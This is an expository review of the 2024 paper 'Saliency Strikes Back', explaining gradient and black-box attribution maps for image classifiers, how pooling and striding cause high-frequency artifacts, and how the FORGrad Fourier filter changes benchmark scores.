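# "Saliency Strikes Back": filtering high frequencies out of gradient explanations (Muzellec, Fel and coauthors, ICML 2024)

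## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Saliency strikes back* (2024) is a machine-learning paper by Sabine Muzellec, Thomas Fel, Victor Boutin, Léo Andéol, Rufin VanRullen and Thomas Serre about heat maps that explain the decisions of image classifiers. The maps that take the least compute come from the classifier's gradient. Muzellec and colleagues claim that these maps score badly because the gradient contains high-frequency artifacts, meaning rapid variation from pixel to pixel that has little to do with the decision. Their filter, FORGrad, removes this variation and brings the gradient maps' scores close to those of maps that take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model.

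### Explanations from the gradient

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each of a set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "puma". An attribution map explains one of these scores by giving each pixel a number for how much it mattered, and is usually displayed as a heat map over the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used one to find out why a standard network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map highlighted the black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few of them.

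The quickest way to make a map is to compute the input gradient, the derivative of the class score f with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass from the output. This requires access to the network's internals, so researchers call methods that use the full input gradient white-box methods.

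Saliency, which Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman introduced in 2013, takes the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. The maps tend to look speckled. They also reflect only how the score responds to infinitesimal changes in the image. Suppose a class score equals the brightness b of some patch until b = 1, and then stays at 1. In an image where b = 2, the gradient is zero, so Saliency assigns the patch zero importance even though the whole score depends on it.

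Integrated Gradients deals with that case by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x_0$, usually black, to the real one:

$$g(x) = (x - x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla_x f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the patch gets the full score of 1.

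SmoothGrad is designed to reduce the speckle by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, $\mathbb{E}_\delta[\nabla_x f(x+\delta)]$, where δ is random noise. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) used 80 copies per image and noise with a standard deviation of one fifth of the input range. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, and SquareGrad averages their squares. The benchmarks also include Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

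### Explanations from queries alone

A black-box method alters the image, runs the network and records the score. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it also works on a model that a company offers only through a web service. Each run is called a query, or forward pass, and more queries require more computation.

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls, so it misses the effect of hiding several patches together. For example, a face may stay recognizable when either one eye or the mouth is hidden, but not when both are. Occlusion would then rate the eye and the mouth as minor.

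RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once. It draws random coarse grids of zeros and ones (7 by 7 is typical), enlarges each grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, multiplies the image by it and runs the network. The map is an average of the N masks $M_i$, weighted by the scores they produced:

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i$$

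A pixel ranks high if the score tended to be high whenever the pixel was visible. The usual setting takes 8,000 queries per image.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) borrowed the Sobol index from the study of physical models. Their masks dim regions by any amount between 0 and 1, which makes the score vary. A region's total Sobol index is the share of that variance that would remain, on average, if only that region varied and all the others stayed fixed, so it includes the region's effects in combination with others. Estimating it takes N(d + 2) queries for d regions and N sampled designs. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and N = 32, for a total of 3,936 queries.

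Novello and colleagues replaced variance with a broader measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). They switch the patches of a 7 by 7 grid on and off at random, then measure how far the joint distribution of a patch's state and the score is from the distribution that would hold if the two were independent. The greater the distance, the more the patch matters. For the same order of error, HSIC needs p queries where Sobol needs p(d + 2), and Novello and colleagues used only 764 or 1,536.

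RISE, Sobol and HSIC all build their maps from coarse grids and interpolate, so the maps come out smooth whatever the network is doing.

Grad-CAM falls between the two groups, and Muzellec and colleagues call it gray-box. It sends the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of small feature maps. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from higher derivatives. Grad-CAM is fast, but its maps lack fine detail. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that such smoothing in effect explains a surrogate for the network, which makes the explanation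 less faithful.

### Scoring a map

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. Comparing the maps with boxes that people drew around the object can lower an accurate map's score, because a network may recognize a car partly by the road under it. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that need no human judgment.

The Deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. The Insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. For this test, a larger area is better. The table gives invented probabilities for a good map and a poor map of one image.

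| Share of pixels removed or added | Good map, Deletion | Good map, Insertion | Poor map, Deletion | Poor map, Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.20** | **0.65** | **0.45** | **0.40** |

Muzellec and colleagues use "faithfulness" in their tables to mean only the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. The good map gets 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and the poor one gets 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05.

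The Deletion and Insertion scores depend on what replaces a missing pixel. For Deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For Insertion, they started from a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval piece of the photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. Novello and colleagues used black in both tests. They preferred Deletion because it starts near the real image, while Insertion starts far from anything the network has seen.

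They also found that coarse, spread-out maps score better on Insertion and sharp ones on Deletion, which matters for any method whose main effect is to smooth a map. When they changed the grid of their own method from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 on MobileNetV2, a small network, Insertion fell from 0.402 to 0.340, while Deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090.

μFidelity works with random sets of pixels instead of a ranking. One picks a set u of fixed size, adds up the attribution inside it, replaces those pixels with the baseline and notes the drop in the score. After many sets, one computes the correlation between the two quantities:

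$$\mu F = \mathrm{Corr}_u\Big(\sum_{i \in u} g(x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_u = x_0]})\Big)$$

Higher scores are better. Novello and colleagues used sets containing 20% of the variables and warned that the estimate typically has an error of about 20%.

Sensitivity, which Muzellec and colleagues list as stability, measures how much adding slight noise to the image changes the map. Lower scores are better, though a map that ignored the image would get a perfect score of zero.

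### Why did seeing inside the model not help?

By 2022, many published scores suggested that gradient methods explained networks less well than black-box methods, which see only inputs and outputs, even though access to every weight ought to let a method do at least as well. Novello and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. On Insertion, where higher is better, the gradient methods Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.357, 0.379 and 0.386, while the black-box methods HSIC and RISE scored 0.481 and 0.554. The gap was much smaller on Deletion, where lower is better, with the gradient methods scoring 0.127 to 0.158, HSIC 0.105 and RISE 0.114. RISE was also much slower than Saliency, taking 8.4 seconds per explanation compared with 0.4.

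Gradient methods do not always score worse than perturbation methods. When Fel and colleagues compared methods on Deletion, Integrated Gradients beat their own Sobol method on three networks out of four, and Occlusion did worse than removing pixels at random. In the HSIC study, VarGrad was second only to RISE on Insertion for ResNet50. Even in the benchmark of Muzellec and colleagues, unfiltered VarGrad and SquareGrad have higher faithfulness on ResNet50 than Sobol or HSIC. It is mainly the simpler gradient methods that score lower, and the gap is largest on Insertion, where spread-out maps score better.

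The black-box methods may also owe some of their success to resembling the metrics used to evaluate them. They hide parts of the image and measure how the model's score changes, as do the Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity metrics. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the objectives of black-box methods align with the metrics.

"Saliency Strikes Back" defends the older gradient methods, though two of its coauthors had helped develop rival methods. Fel had coauthored both the Sobol and HSIC papers, and Serre had coauthored the Sobol paper.

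### Spatial frequency

To find an answer, Muzellec and colleagues examined how quickly the values of a map change across the image. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 is the sum of a constant row, 2, 2, 2, 2, and a row that flips sign at every step, +1, −1, +1, −1. The constant part has frequency zero, and the flipping part has the highest frequency that a row of pixels can hold. Removing the flipping part leaves 2, 2, 2, 2, which has the same average as the original row but no contrast between neighbors.

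The discrete Fourier transform performs this split for any image. For a map φ of width W and height H it computes

$$\hat{\varphi}(u,v) = \sum_{x,y} \varphi(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux/W + vy/H)}$$

where u and v count how many full waves fit across the width and the height. The absolute value of the result is the strength of that wave in the map. Low frequencies describe broad patches, such as a warm area over a dog's head, and high frequencies describe edges and speckle. The transform loses nothing, so one can set some of the waves to zero and turn the rest back into an image. A low-pass filter does this to every wave above a chosen cut-off frequency.

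To compare methods, Muzellec and colleagues averaged the strengths over 1,000 images and then over all directions, which leaves one value per frequency. They call the resulting curve the Fourier signature. Fitting a straight line to it gives a single number, the power/frequency slope. The closer this negative slope is to zero, the more fine variation a map contains.

The white-box maps had more power at high frequencies than the black-box maps, and Grad-CAM fell in between. Part of that difference was to be expected because RISE, Sobol and HSIC use coarse grids. The signature cannot show whether the extra detail in the gradient maps reflects the network's decision.

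### From "Gradient strikes back" to ICML

The paper first appeared online in July 2023 as "Gradient strikes back", with five authors. Boutin joined later. Muzellec is first author of the published version and Fel is second. The team's affiliations include Brown University, the French research agency CNRS, the Institute of Mathematics of Toulouse and the railway company SNCF. Muzellec and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vienna from 21 to 27 July 2024.

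The paper's emphasis changed between versions. In the first abstract, the authors asked why "prediction-based" methods beat "gradient-based" ones and noted that the two differ in frequency content. They pointed to downsampling inside the network as a source of the difference and suggested aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely. They ended with a new ranking that put gradient-based methods at the top. At that stage they counted Grad-CAM as a prediction-based method, and they added the gray-box family later.

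The last version of the abstract opens with a defect of white-box methods and focuses on FORGrad, which it mentions by name. It no longer explains what causes the high frequencies, though the paper still does. It also no longer claims that filtered white-box methods outperform black-box methods, which the paper describes as more accurate, but says that they "compete effectively" with them.

The abstract also changed between the third and fourth versions, from "noise" to "artifacts". Noise suggests random error, which averaging over enough samples would remove. An artifact is a regular by-product of the network, so by using that word the authors commit to identifying which part of the network produces it.

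## Where do the high frequencies in gradient maps come from?

Muzellec and colleagues first found the extra high-frequency power of white-box maps on ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50. The power of the white-box maps extends across almost the whole spectrum, while the black-box maps have most of theirs at low frequencies. They report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention.

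White-box maps therefore have power/frequency slopes closer to zero. Muzellec and colleagues call these slopes "lower" in one passage, which contradicts their definition unless they mean less steep.

All the white-box methods start from the input gradient, so Muzellec and colleagues looked for the source of the high frequencies there, following the gradient backward through the network layer by layer.

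### The backward pass through a pooling layer

Convolutional networks shrink an image in stages, often with pooling layers. A pooling layer divides its input into small windows and passes on one number per window, the largest value in max-pooling or the mean in average-pooling. In the backward pass, the layer receives one gradient value per window and distributes it over the window's pixels. Max-pooling gives the whole gradient to the largest pixel, because only that pixel affected the output, and zero to the others. Average-pooling gives every pixel an equal share.

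Suppose a row of four pixels is pooled in two windows of two, the first pixel in each window is the larger one, and the gradient arriving from the layer above is (4, 4). Max-pooling turns this gradient into (4, 0, 4, 0), and average-pooling turns it into (2, 2, 2, 2). Their Fourier coefficients are (8, 0, 8, 0) and (8, 0, 0, 0), respectively. The first coefficient is the sum of the row, and the third is the strength of the wave that flips sign at every pixel. A low-pass filter that sets the third coefficient to zero turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), the gradient of the average-pooling network.

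The example follows from a general rule. Placing a zero after every value in a row of N values repeats the row's spectrum:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{new}}(k) = \hat{g}(k \bmod N)$$

The gradient's low-frequency content therefore reappears at high frequencies with the same strength. A second pooling layer repeats the spectrum again. If a single gradient value of 8 goes back through two max-pooling layers, it becomes (8, 0) and then (8, 0, 0, 0), which has equal strength at every frequency.

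| Backward pass | Gradient over four pixels | Fourier coefficients | Slope over frequencies 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One max-pooling layer, from (4, 4) | (4, 0, 4, 0) | (8, 0, 8, 0) | 0 |
| Two max-pooling layers, from 8 | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (8, 8, 8, 8) | 0 |
| One or two average-pooling layers | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (8, 0, 0, 0) | −4 |

Real gradients are less regular, because the position of the largest pixel depends on the image. If it is the second pixel in the first window and the first pixel in the second window, the gradient becomes (0, 4, 4, 0). Its extra strength is at the middle frequency, where a real difference between the two windows would also appear, so no filter can separate the two. The convolutions between pooling layers also change the pattern. Passing (4, 0, 4, 0) back through a convolution with weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives (2, 2, 2, 2) if the row wraps around at its ends, but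 a network may not learn weights this smooth.

### Trained, untrained and average-pooling networks

To see whether this happens in practice, Muzellec and colleagues computed the slope of the gradient at every layer of three versions of ResNet50V2: one trained on ImageNet, one with random weights, and one that used average-pooling at every downsampling step. In the block nearest the prediction, the gradient showed no strong high-frequency artifact. After the gradient passed back through a downsampling step, a checkerboard appeared in the trained and random-weight networks, and the high frequencies grew toward the input. The checkerboard was much weaker in the average-pooling network.

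The trained and untrained networks had nearly the same profile, so the pattern must come largely from the architecture. Muzellec and colleagues add in their conference slides that the effect accumulates with depth and that training does not reduce it.

In the main text, Muzellec and colleagues also cite a jump in the slope at each pooling step between ResNet blocks. This is weaker evidence, because the gradient changes size there and the signature changes length. They warn in the appendix against comparing slopes across blocks. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids this problem, and in that comparison the average-pooling network has the more negative slopes.

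VGG16, an older and simpler network, gave much the same result. Its convolutions smoothed the gradient within each block, and each max-pooling layer made it rough again. After max-pooling, the signature rose toward the highest frequencies, whereas after average-pooling, high-frequency power fell below its level after the convolutions and the checkerboard disappeared.

### Max-pooling or striding?

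The ResNet experiment does not separate two possible causes of the high frequencies, max-pooling and strided convolutions, because Muzellec and colleagues replaced both when they built the average-pooling version. A strided convolution moves its window by more than one pixel at a time, so it shrinks the image without picking a maximum.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that strided convolutions can produce uneven gradients on their own. If a window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, some pixels lie in two windows and others in only one. With every weight and every incoming gradient value set to 1, three such windows give the pixels gradients of 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. In two dimensions, some pixels get four times the gradient of others.

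Odena and colleagues also saw the effect in image generators that learn from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator. The generated images had strong artifacts when the discriminator's first layer was a convolution with a stride of 2, and very mild ones when it was an ordinary convolution. They found both a regular checkerboard and a less organized high-frequency pattern in pictures from DeepDream, a program that alters an image by following a network's gradient. They attributed the less organized pattern to max-pooling. That fits the arithmetic above, since windows overlap the same way in every image but the position of the largest pixel varies.

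In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also named strided convolutions and pooling as sources of checkerboards in the gradient, though they did not claim to understand the high-frequency patterns fully. Muzellec and colleagues cite both articles, so it is odd that they call the effect of max-pooling "surprising". Their contribution was to measure this effect layer by layer and connect it to the scores of attribution maps.

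Some of the "max-pooling" in Muzellec and colleagues' ResNet may have been striding. In Debian's copy of the Keras deep-learning library, the pooling layer on ResNetV2's shortcut connections has a window of one pixel. With only one pixel to choose from, a layer with a stride of 2 simply keeps every second pixel. Its backward pass still produces (4, 0, 4, 0). Muzellec and colleagues do not say which implementation they used, but they call the layer MaxPooling2D, which is Keras's name for it. If they used Keras, the jumps between ResNet blocks are an effect of striding.

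VGG16 is the cleaner test because all its convolutions have a stride of 1, so replacing max-pooling with average-pooling changes only how the gradient is distributed within each pooling window. The large difference between the two versions is good evidence that max-pooling causes high frequencies even without strided convolutions.

Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 introduced less high-frequency content per layer than a stride of 2, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. The slope may be too crude a measure to show a difference between strides of 2 and 4, since in the table above it is zero after both one and two max-pooling layers.

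Even with a stride of 1, max-pooling does not distribute the gradient evenly. For pixels with the values (1, 5, 2, 3) and overlapping windows of two, the 5 is the maximum in two windows and the 3 in one. An incoming gradient of (2, 2, 2) becomes (0, 4, 0, 2). Picking a maximum therefore roughens the gradient even without downsampling, and a larger stride adds to the effect. The experiment cannot show how much each contributes, because changing the stride also changes the size of every later layer's output, which makes the slopes hard to compare.

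Pooling and striding together may not explain all of the high frequencies in gradient maps. In the ResNet with average pooling, the signature still appeared at the highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues suspect leftover effects of striding, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that they had replaced the strided convolutions.

### Differentiation as a high-pass filter

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, offer an explanation that does not depend on any particular layer. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so any gradient exaggerates the fast variations in a function. Suppose that a class score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as

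$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 100x$$

Suppose the score is sin x + (sin 100x)/100. The second term is a ripple one hundredth the size of the first, so it barely affects the score. But the derivative is cos x + cos 100x, in which the ripple is as large as the main trend.

Averaging over perturbed inputs works in the other direction. If SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to x, the average shrinks the fast term by a factor of more than 200,000 and leaves the slow term almost unchanged. For noise with standard deviation σ, the two effects together multiply the component at frequency ω, up to a constant phase factor, by

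$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This is a band-pass filter, which suppresses both very slow and very fast variation. Its response peaks at ω = 1/(2πσ), so the noise level determines which variations the map reflects. Changing it may therefore change how the map ranks the pixels.

Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the argument to averages of squared gradients, as in SquareGrad, but their formula for these fails even for a single wave. The square of cos 100x is never negative, so averaging cannot cancel it out. With enough noise the average is one half, but their formula gives zero.

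The same explanation applies to black-box methods. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that RISE and Occlusion also estimate a kind of slope, but by comparing the scores of two clearly different images. In the example, moving x from 0 to 1 changes the score by about 0.836, and the ripple accounts for less than 1% of that change. The coarse masks smooth the result further. Black-box maps would therefore be smoother than gradient maps even for a network without pooling.

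The word "frequency" has a different meaning here than in the work of Muzellec and colleagues. For Mehrpanah and colleagues it describes how quickly the class score rises and falls as the value of a pixel changes. In a Fourier signature it describes how quickly a map changes from one pixel to the next. The two can come apart completely:

- If a score is the sum of sin 100x over all pixels, it varies very fast with each pixel's value. On a uniformly gray image, though, every pixel has the same gradient, so the map is flat.
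- If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels with the weights 3, 1, 3, 1, it has no ripples at all. Yet its gradient map is (3, 1, 3, 1), which varies as fast across the image as a map can.

Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the two kinds of frequency tend to occur together in practice. Their evidence is mostly visual. SmoothGrad maps of ResNet50 become smoother across the image as the noise increases. A plausible reason is that neighboring pixels usually differ slightly in brightness. If the score rises and falls quickly as the input changes, even a slight difference can flip the sign of the gradient and make the map look speckled.

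In their paper on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that such fast variation comes from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and are used in most vision networks. Earlier studies suggest that networks with these units have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. This would apply to an average-pooling network too, but it would not produce a regular checkerboard, which uneven sharing in the backward pass explains better. Neither group measured how much of a typical map's high-frequency power comes from each source.

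### Vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues leave open what causes the high frequencies in transformers. They note that filtering helps ViT less than it helps convolutional networks, and attribute this to ViT's smoother gradients and lack of max-pooling and striding. But ViT does use striding in its first layer, the patch embedding. This layer typically cuts the image into squares 16 pixels wide and applies the same learned weights to each, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16.

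*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, February 2026) traced grid-like artifacts in transformer maps to the patch embedding and to attention. A small example reproduces the effect of the patch embedding. With two-pixel patches, weights of 3 and 1 and an incoming gradient of (1, 1), the backward pass gives (3, 1, 3, 1), a pattern that repeats with every patch. In a real transformer with an image 224 pixels wide, the pattern repeats 14 times across the image, while the flicker from a stride-2 pooling layer at full resolution would repeat 112 times. A low-pass filter would therefore have to remove much more of the map to erase the patch grid, which may be another reason why filtering helps ViT less.

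Wróbel and colleagues also describe a second source of high frequencies, which resembles the account of Mehrpanah and colleagues. They write each layer as a matrix that multiplies the input but also depends on it, as attention weights do. For a single number this is f(x) = a(x)·x, and the product rule gives

$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

If a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin 100x, the first term, a(x), stays within 1% of 1. The second term, x a′(x) = x cos 100x, swings between about −1 and 1 when x is near 1. The attribution method DAVE discards this second term at every layer.

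That step does not remove the grid, because the grid is part of the first term. Adding noise to the pixels does not reliably remove it either, since the patch boundaries stay where they are. DAVE therefore also computes maps for flipped, shifted and slightly rotated copies of the image, returns each map to the original position, and averages them. Odena and colleagues had seen a similar effect in DeepDream, where applying the network at a different position at each step reduced the artifacts.

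Wróbel and colleagues support their diagnosis mainly with pictures, in which the grid fades once DAVE averages over the moved copies. Their tests of B-cos networks, which are designed to be interpretable, allow a rough check on the role of the patch embedding. They tested a B-cos transformer with and without a convolutional stem (convolutional layers at the input). On composites of four images, 88% of the positive attribution in the network's built-in explanations fell on the correct image with the stem, and 80% without it. For Gradient × Input the figure was about 55% in both cases, so the stem did not help the plain gradient maps on this test.

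## How does FORGrad work, and how much does it improve the scores?

FORGrad, short for "FOurier Reparation of the Gradients", filters the gradient after backpropagation, without changing the network. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling would also smooth the gradient, but it would change the network being explained.

### From gradient to filtered map

For a single image, the procedure has five steps:

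1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels.
2. Apply the discrete Fourier transform to the gradient.
3. Set every wave with a frequency above the cut-off σ to zero.
4. Transform the result back into a gradient the size of the image.
5. Build the attribution map from this filtered gradient.

In symbols, the filtered gradient is

$$\nabla^{\sigma}_x f(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x f(x)) \odot K^{\sigma}\big)$$

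where K is a grid with ones at the low frequencies and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that the gradient over four pixels is (5, 3, 1, −1). This is the sum of (4, 4, 0, 0) and the fastest possible flicker, (1, −1, 1, −1). Removing the highest frequency leaves (4, 4, 0, 0). Saliency would have ranked the first pixel above the second and given some importance to the other two. After filtering, the first two pixels tie and the others get nothing.

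The last step depends on the method. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients combine many filtered gradients. Gradient × Input multiplies the filtered gradient by the pixel values, which can bring fine detail back. If the four pixels have the values 1, ½, 1, ½, the map becomes (4, 2, 0, 0). The edge between the first two pixels comes from the picture, not from the gradient.

In the first version of the paper, Muzellec and colleagues define the filter as a square that keeps waves with up to σ cycles across the width and the height. For a 224 × 224 image and a cut-off of σ = 10, the filter keeps 21 × 21 = 441 of 50,176 coefficients, or less than 1%. The shortest wave it keeps along either axis is about 22 pixels long. A stride-2 pooling layer at full resolution produces a checkerboard that repeats every two pixels, so this cut-off removes far more than the checkerboard.

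The same version contains a theoretical argument for the filter. If the gradient is a smooth true signal plus random noise equally strong at all frequencies, a cut-off of 10 removes about 99% of the noise's energy and none of the signal. But this assumes that the true gradient has no frequencies above the cut-off, which is the point in dispute.

### Choosing the cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues choose a cut-off for each combination of network and method. They try a series of evenly spaced values, score the resulting maps on 1,280 images from ImageNet's validation set, and keep the value with the highest average faithfulness, the Insertion score I minus the Deletion score D:

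$$\sigma^{*} = \arg\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{1280}\sum_{i=1}^{1280} \big[I(\varphi_\sigma(x_i)) - D(\varphi_\sigma(x_i))\big]$$

Muzellec, Fel and coauthors illustrate the search for a cut-off with Gradient × Input. As they lower the cut-off σ from 224 (no filtering), faithfulness first fluctuates around its original value, then climbs to a peak near σ = 10, while the speckles merge into larger patches over the object. At σ = 5 the map is too diffuse to be informative, and the score falls to zero once the filter has removed everything.

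The benchmark scores come from a separate set of 1,280 images, so they can't reflect mere overfitting of the cut-off to the tuning images, although the cut-off can still be overfitted to the metric. If "no filtering" is among the candidates, tuning can't lower the average faithfulness on the tuning images, so we should expect some improvement on similar images even if the removed frequencies weren't artifacts. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its direction, and the metrics not used for tuning are a more independent test.

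Tuning also complicates the comparison with black-box methods, which have their own settings. For example, HSIC's scores vary with its grid size, so choosing that size for each network by the same rule might raise them too.

FORGrad uses the same cut-off for all images. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that the best value depends strongly on the dataset, perhaps more than on the network, and that choosing one for each image might work better but would take more computation. Users may skip the search for the best value, since DEEL's *FORGrad*, the filter's documentation in the open-source library Xplique, recommends a default of 15 for images 224 pixels wide.

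### Results on ResNet50

The table shows the scores before and after filtering. Higher is better for faithfulness and μFidelity, and lower is better for stability. The last column gives the time needed to explain 100 images on an Nvidia T4 graphics card, with filtering where it applies.

| Method | Faithfulness | μFidelity | Stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.89 |
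| Gradient × Input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 7.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 | 40.6 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 | 40.9 |
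| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 4.61 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

With FORGrad, SmoothGrad's faithfulness score improves the most and overtakes every unfiltered method except RISE. Saliency's score improves by more than half but stays below those of Grad-CAM++ and the three black-box methods in the table. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which already had the best white-box scores, don't improve. VarGrad's score falls by 0.01, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) later reported smaller gains for Saliency and Integrated Gradients.

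The argument for FORGrad is therefore mainly its speed. Filtered SmoothGrad comes within 0.04 of RISE's score in about a thirteenth of the time, and filtered Saliency is about 700 times as fast as RISE. The filter adds almost no computing time. Some methods ran slightly faster with it, presumably because of measurement noise. These times do not include the search for the cut-off, which is needed only once for each network and method.

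Guided Backpropagation gets less attention than SmoothGrad but offers a better trade-off between score and speed. After filtering, it reaches 0.35 in about 7 seconds, while SmoothGrad takes 48 seconds to reach 0.37. Grad-CAM++ is even faster and scores 0.33 without a filter.

The results are mixed on the two metrics not used for tuning. μFidelity rises only for SquareGrad, stays the same for two methods and falls slightly for four. Stability improves for four methods and gets worse for three. These results contradict the statement by Muzellec and colleagues in their conference slides that FORGrad "improves the score on all other metrics".

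The first version of the paper reported that FORGrad raised μFidelity on ResNet50 from 0.07 to 0.15 for Saliency and from 0.08 to 0.19 for SmoothGrad. In the published benchmark, the unfiltered scores are already 0.40 and 0.45, and filtering no longer improves them.

### ConvNeXt and ViT

The other two networks give the following faithfulness scores:

| Method | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
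| Gradient × Input | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| SquareGrad | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| HSIC | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sobol | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On ConvNeXt, filtering raises the scores of the seven white-box methods by about 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.06 on ResNet50. Insertion and Deletion use the same black baseline here, so a random ordering of the pixels would score zero on average. Unfiltered Saliency and SquareGrad are therefore no better than chance, and VarGrad is worse. Filtering raises all three above chance, but every filtered method still scores below HSIC, Sobol and RISE.

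Integrated Gradients was the only competitive white-box method on ConvNeXt, but FORGrad lowers its score by more than a third. This is odd because the cut-off was chosen to maximize faithfulness, and leaving the gradient unfiltered would have kept the score at 0.11. Either the search did not include the option of no filtering, or the best cut-off on the tuning images did not carry over to the test images.

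On ViT the average gain is only about 0.02, and most of it comes from SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. Still, filtering raises the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.19 to 0.21, the highest of all the methods tested on this network. Before filtering, it was second to HSIC, which scores 0.20.

### Do white-box methods take over the ranking?

Muzellec and colleagues also combine the metrics into one score, faithfulness plus μFidelity minus stability, and list the five best methods for each network. They interpret the results as evidence that filtering brings white-box methods to the top. The first version of the paper used a different formula, and white-box methods went from one of the top five places on ResNet50 to all five. In the published ranking, they hold four of those places both before and after filtering, and the change comes from the other two networks.

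The result depends heavily on stability. Another ranking by Muzellec and colleagues adds up only faithfulness and μFidelity, and it gives white-box methods fewer places:

| Network | White-box methods in the top five, with stability | Without stability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| ViT | 3 → 4 | 2 → 2 |

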